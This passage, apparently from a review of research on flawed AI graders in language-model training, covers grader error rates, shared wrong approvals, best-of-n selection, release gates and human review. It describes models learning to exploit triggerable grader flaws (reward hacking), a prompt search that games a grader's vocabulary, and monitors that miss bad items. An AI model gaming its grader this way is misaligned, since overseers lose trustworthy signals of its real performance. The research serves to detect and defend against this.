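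The most optimistic result comes from *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye, April 2026). They trained Qwen3 8B to write short Python programs, using unit tests as the accurate reward. Each time a question came up, they reversed all the test results for its group of answers with a fixed probability. With up to 20% of groups reversed, the trained model's average score on new problems stayed within one percentage point of the 89.0% it reached with accurate rewards, although the confidence intervals allow a loss of nearly three points at 20%. The model lost about two points with 30% reversed and did substantially worse at 40%.

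Reversing whole groups is a fairly mild error. It changes the sign of every advantage in the group, so if it happens with probability p, the average advantage is (1 − 2p) times the correct one and still has the correct sign when p is below 50%. Errors in individual answers did more damage. Reversing 10% of answers separately lowered the best score by 3.6 points, and reversing 10% of individual test results lowered it by 4.6.

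These error rates are also less severe than they sound. Reversing 20% of verdicts gives a TPR and a TNR of 0.8, so J is 0.6. Reversing 30% gives a J of 0.4. The typical code-feedback grader's J of 0.21 corresponds to reversing about 40% of verdicts, and training clearly suffered at that rate. The experiment's "good enough" finding therefore doesn't apply to a grader that weak.

Plesner and colleagues also replaced the unit tests with AI graders that predicted whether each test would pass. With a 30-billion-parameter grader, the trained model's score peaked at 87.1%. With a 4-billion-parameter grader, it peaked early at 70.4%, then fell to 65.2% while the scores the grader gave kept rising. Both graders approved more than 90% of the correct work, so checking only the true positive rate would have missed the problem. The study ran each grader only once, and the paper doesn't establish which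 errors caused the decline.

### Wrong approvals that recur

Real graders often make the same mistake whenever they see the same kind of answer. These mistakes don't average out, because they keep rewarding the same wrong behaviour. Whether they do more harm than random errors seems to depend on how widely that behaviour earns undeserved reward.

Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, tested this in July using natural errors in unit tests. A standard set of programming tasks has about three tests per task, and some wrong programs always pass them. Zhang trained one copy of a small coding model with these tests and another with about 105 stricter tests per task, using the same 250 tasks, 400 training steps and five random seeds. Zhang chose the main questions in advance and set a loss of 1.5 points as the limit for calling the weak tests harmless.

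About 15% of the programs that earned a reward from the weak tests failed the strict ones. These wrong approvals raised the training reward by 8.4 points, but on new tasks the model trained with weak tests was only 0.2 points worse, with an upper bound of 0.75. The share of wrong approvals didn't grow, even when Zhang trained two other models for 800 steps. The untrained models already wrote the same kinds of wrong programs, so training appears to have preserved existing mistakes without teaching new ones.

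This result does not justify using weak graders in general, for two reasons. Only about half of the wrongly rewarded programs contained real errors, because some of the strict tests were faulty. Training also improved both copies by only 1.6 to 2.9 points on the new tasks, so a loss of 0.75 points would be a quarter or more of the gain.

In Zhang's experiment, each weak set of tests accepted its own wrong programs. In *Wrong the Same Way*, Li, Pandey and Chen (2026) varied the number of problems on which the reward accepted the same wrong answer. They trained a tiny model on 64 multiplication problems. The reward always accepted the correct answer and one wrong answer per problem, so the error rate stayed fixed. Before training, wrong answers made up about 13% of what the reward accepted.

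| | Each problem accepts its own wrong answer | All problems accept the same wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong share of accepted answers after training | 2.5% | 16.0% |
| Accuracy after training | 97.4% | 84.0% |

The difference arises because all the problems train the same model. When the grader accepts a wrong answer on one problem, the model becomes more likely to give that answer on every problem, and a rejection has the opposite effect. If the grader rejects the answer on most problems, the model largely stops giving it, but if the grader accepts it on all of them, training never discourages it. The effect disappeared when Li and colleagues gave each problem a separate copy of the model.

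The 16.0% is an average over ten runs that ranged from 2% to 56%, so a shared error doesn't always take over. With GRPO and groups of eight, though, the share of wrong answers rose by about 66 percentage points when all problems shared the error. In another test, the reward accepted both a shared wrong answer and separate ones. Correcting the shared error left the model up to 38 points more accurate than correcting the separate ones, even though both corrections removed the same number of wrong approvals and would therefore result in the same TNR.

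### What spreads to new questions?

Another November experiment used real AI graders and larger models. Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, trained two models of 7 to 8 billion parameters to answer factual questions or say "I don't know". An accepted answer scored 1, a rejected one scored 0, and "I don't know" scored 0.5. With a perfect grader, answering scores higher on average than "I don't know" only if the model is right more than half the time. With a TNR of 0.25, even a wrong answer scores 0.75 on average, so "I don't know" is never the higher-scoring choice.

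At its default threshold, a grader based on Qwen3.5-9B accepted 70–80% of the answers that models gave before training. The models it trained learned to answer every question. One of them, Llama-3.1-8B, gave 18 wrong answers per 100 new questions, compared with 11 when an answer key supplied the reward.

The grader's individual mistakes hardly carried over to new questions. On training questions, a grader approved the wrong answers of the model it had trained 34 percentage points more often than other graders did, but on new questions the difference was only three points. The model had mostly memorised the wrongly approved answers to particular training questions.

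Errors about a whole kind of question did spread, and they appeared when Yue and Vance tried to make the grader less lenient. They raised its threshold until it accepted only 35% of the untrained model's answers. It then rejected 11 of the 12 correct training answers about capitals of former states, such as Yugoslavia. After training, Llama refused to name 98% of such capitals that it had known before, although it still gave most of them correctly when the researchers blocked "I don't know". In a looser set-up, changing only those 12 verdicts among 750 training questions raised the refusal rate from 5% to 90%.

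A majority vote of five graders, made equally strict, didn't solve the problem. The graders shared the same doubts, and the two trained models refused to name 85% and 95% of the capitals they had known. The graders' errors were wrong rejections, so the experiment doesn't directly show that wrong approvals of a whole kind of question spread in the same way. A grader's preference for long answers did spread to the trained model, which gave longer answers to new questions in all eight runs.

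It would be wise to check a stricter grader's rejections by topic before training with it, because overall accuracy and refusal rate looked normal in this experiment even when a model had stopped answering nearly a whole category.

### Errors that a model can learn to trigger

Wrong approvals do the most harm when they depend on something the model can put into any answer, such as a particular phrase, because the model can then earn a reward without doing the task. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) planted errors like this in a checker for simple arithmetic tasks. According to Gupta and Joshi's review, one error reduced accuracy from 85.6% to 0.6%, and another held it at 64.3%. A third, which worked only half the time, had no such effect. The study concludes that the overall error rate and J both predict the outcome poorly.

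A better predictor of which flaw a model will exploit first is how often the model already gives that kind of flawed answer, multiplied by how often the grader accepts it. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, measured this product before training. In the 12 main runs in which a model came to exploit its grader, the first flaw it exploited always had the highest product, but had the highest acceptance rate in only six. A flaw that a grader always accepts may do little harm if the model never produces it.

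Exploitation occurred only on hard questions. This fits how GRPO calculates advantages, because a wrongly approved answer to a hard question is often the only one rewarded in its group, and a lone reward produces the largest advantage. Lyu and colleagues had made the flaws more common by adding them to earlier training data. Without this addition, they saw no exploitation within 300 steps, so the experiment shows which flaw a model is likely to exploit first, but not how often this happens in ordinary training.

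### Why the studies disagree

Gupta and Joshi argue that most of the disagreement arises because studies examined different kinds of error. In their account, random errors mainly slow training. Recurring errors that a model can't trigger at will reduce accuracy somewhat or stay contained, and errors that it can trigger may cause training to stall or collapse. The April result therefore doesn't conflict with the collapses, because reversing a random group of verdicts gives the model nothing to exploit. The errors in the July experiment recurred, but each was tied to a particular task.

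The November multiplication experiment, which appeared after this review, plausibly suggests that an error becomes more dangerous as more questions share it, even at the same error rate. Li and colleagues suggest that earlier studies differed in how widely their errors were shared, but they haven't measured this in a full-sized language model.

This explanation seems right, though the evidence for it is narrow. Of the 46 studies in the review that trained a model, 44 used a Qwen model, and most of the tasks were mathematical. The review also leaves some disagreements unresolved, including why random rewards improved one Qwen model's mathematics scores so much.

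A team with a lenient grader can't know in advance which of the grader's errors the model will find. The grader can also get worse as the model improves. In one study the review covers, a grader's TNR fell from 0.68 to 0.17 as it judged answers from stronger models. Another study trained a model with a weak grader of medical answers. Among the criteria the grader newly marked as met, the share it got wrong rose from 39% to 65% during training. It therefore makes sense to label some of the model's current answers throughout training instead of relying on a TNR measured at the start.

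### Choosing the best of several answers

A grader can change a system's behaviour without training it. In best-of-n selection, a model writes n answers and the user sees the one with the highest score. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, points out that adding a constant to every score does not change which answer is chosen.

A lenient pass-or-fail grader is much less useful. Suppose again that 30% of answers are right and that the system picks at random among those the grader passes. With eight answers and a perfect grader, the system would choose a right answer 94% of the time. With the typical code-feedback grader, it would do so only 35% of the time, because only 35% of the answers that grader passes are right. Generating 100 answers instead of eight wouldn't help, since nearly every group of eight already contains an answer that passes.

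A larger n can even make the choice worse if the grader gives its highest scores to a rare kind of bad answer. If such answers make up 1% of what the model writes, at least one appears in about 8% of groups of eight and about 63% of groups of 100, and the grader would pick a bad answer from each of those groups.

Teams make a similar selection when they try several prompts and keep the one with the best score. In a production case that Wahi describes, an automatic search found a prompt that raised the pass rate for the system's explanations from 23.1% to 80.0%. The new prompt used vocabulary that the grader scored highly, but the system was no more precise at identifying defects. Unlike a bad choice among eight answers, a bad prompt affects every later answer until someone replaces it.

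### Release gates

Some teams release a new version only if its pass rate reaches a fixed level. With the typical code-feedback grader, a version with only 71% good answers would meet a 90% threshold, and one with no good answers would have a 75% pass rate.

The team would have to set the gate at about 93.9% to require 90% good answers. This gate works only while the grader's error rates stay the same. If the new version's mistakes were harder to spot and the TNR fell from 0.25 to 0.17, the same gate would admit a version with 84% good answers.

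*When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues, 2026) cites an evaluation of a system that advises on the care of children. The AI graders agreed with physicians on a graded safety scale, but when asked for a pass or a fail, they passed 89–100% of the answers that physicians had rated unsafe, a TNR of at most 0.11. A team that uses an AI grader as a gate therefore needs to measure its TNR with the same prompt and threshold that the gate will use.

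Abou Mrad and colleagues recommend comparing the new version of a system with the old one on cases not used in development. Independent assessors should make the comparison without knowing which version wrote each answer or how the grader scored it. The cases need replacing once their results start to guide revisions, because the team would then be selecting for success on them.

### Sending doubtful cases to people

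Many systems send an item to a human reviewer when its score is low or the graders disagree. This saves time, but it relies on at least one grader detecting the problem. If every grader gives every item an 8 or a 9, a rule that flags scores below 6 or gaps of three points will flag nothing.

The table shows the pass-or-fail version for 10,000 items, of which 750 are bad. Three graders judge each item, and a person reviews any item that at least one grader rejects.

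| Each grader's error rates | Do the graders make the same mistakes? | Items sent to a person | Bad items sent | Bad items nobody reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TPR 0.96, TNR 0.91 | No, their errors are independent | 1,816 | 749 | 1 |
| TPR 0.96, TNR 0.25 | No, their errors are independent | 1,500 | 434 | 316 |
| TPR 0.96, TNR 0.25 | Yes, on every item | 558 | 188 | 562 |
| TPR 0.999, TNR 0.02 | Yes, on every item | 24 | 15 | 735 |

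The most lenient panel sends its reviewers only 24 items and misses 98% of all bad items. The reviewers would have little work and might reasonably think the system was doing well. A grader that monitors a coding agent has the same weakness if people see only the actions it flags, so the grader is worth testing with planted flaws first.

Abou Mrad and colleagues therefore recommend that people also review a random sample of unflagged cases. If disagreement triggers review, that means including some cases on which the graders agreed. The team should analyse any extra reviews of high-risk cases separately.

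A small sample of unflagged items can show that a panel is very lenient. In the third row of the table, about 6% of the unflagged items are bad, so a random sample of 50 has a 95% chance of including at least one bad item. Showing that a panel is safe takes a larger sample. If a person checks 100 unflagged items and finds no bad ones, up to about 3% of the rest could still be bad, which may be far too many in medicine.

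The reviewers shouldn't see the grader's verdict. In a mammography study that Abou Mrad and colleagues cite, wrong suggestions from an AI system roughly halved the accuracy of experienced radiologists. A reviewer who sees "pass" beside a bad answer may likewise pass it, and the audit would then confirm the grader's mistake.

Reviewers also need the source material, because some errors are invisible in the answer alone. For example, an AI-written note of a medical visit can read well even if it leaves out the instruction to seek emergency care if chest pain returns. In tests of eight designs, AI graders noticed added or altered facts in such notes but detected missing ones little better than chance. Asking them to check for completeness didn't fix this. Detection partly recovered only when the graders compared each fact in the transcript with the note.
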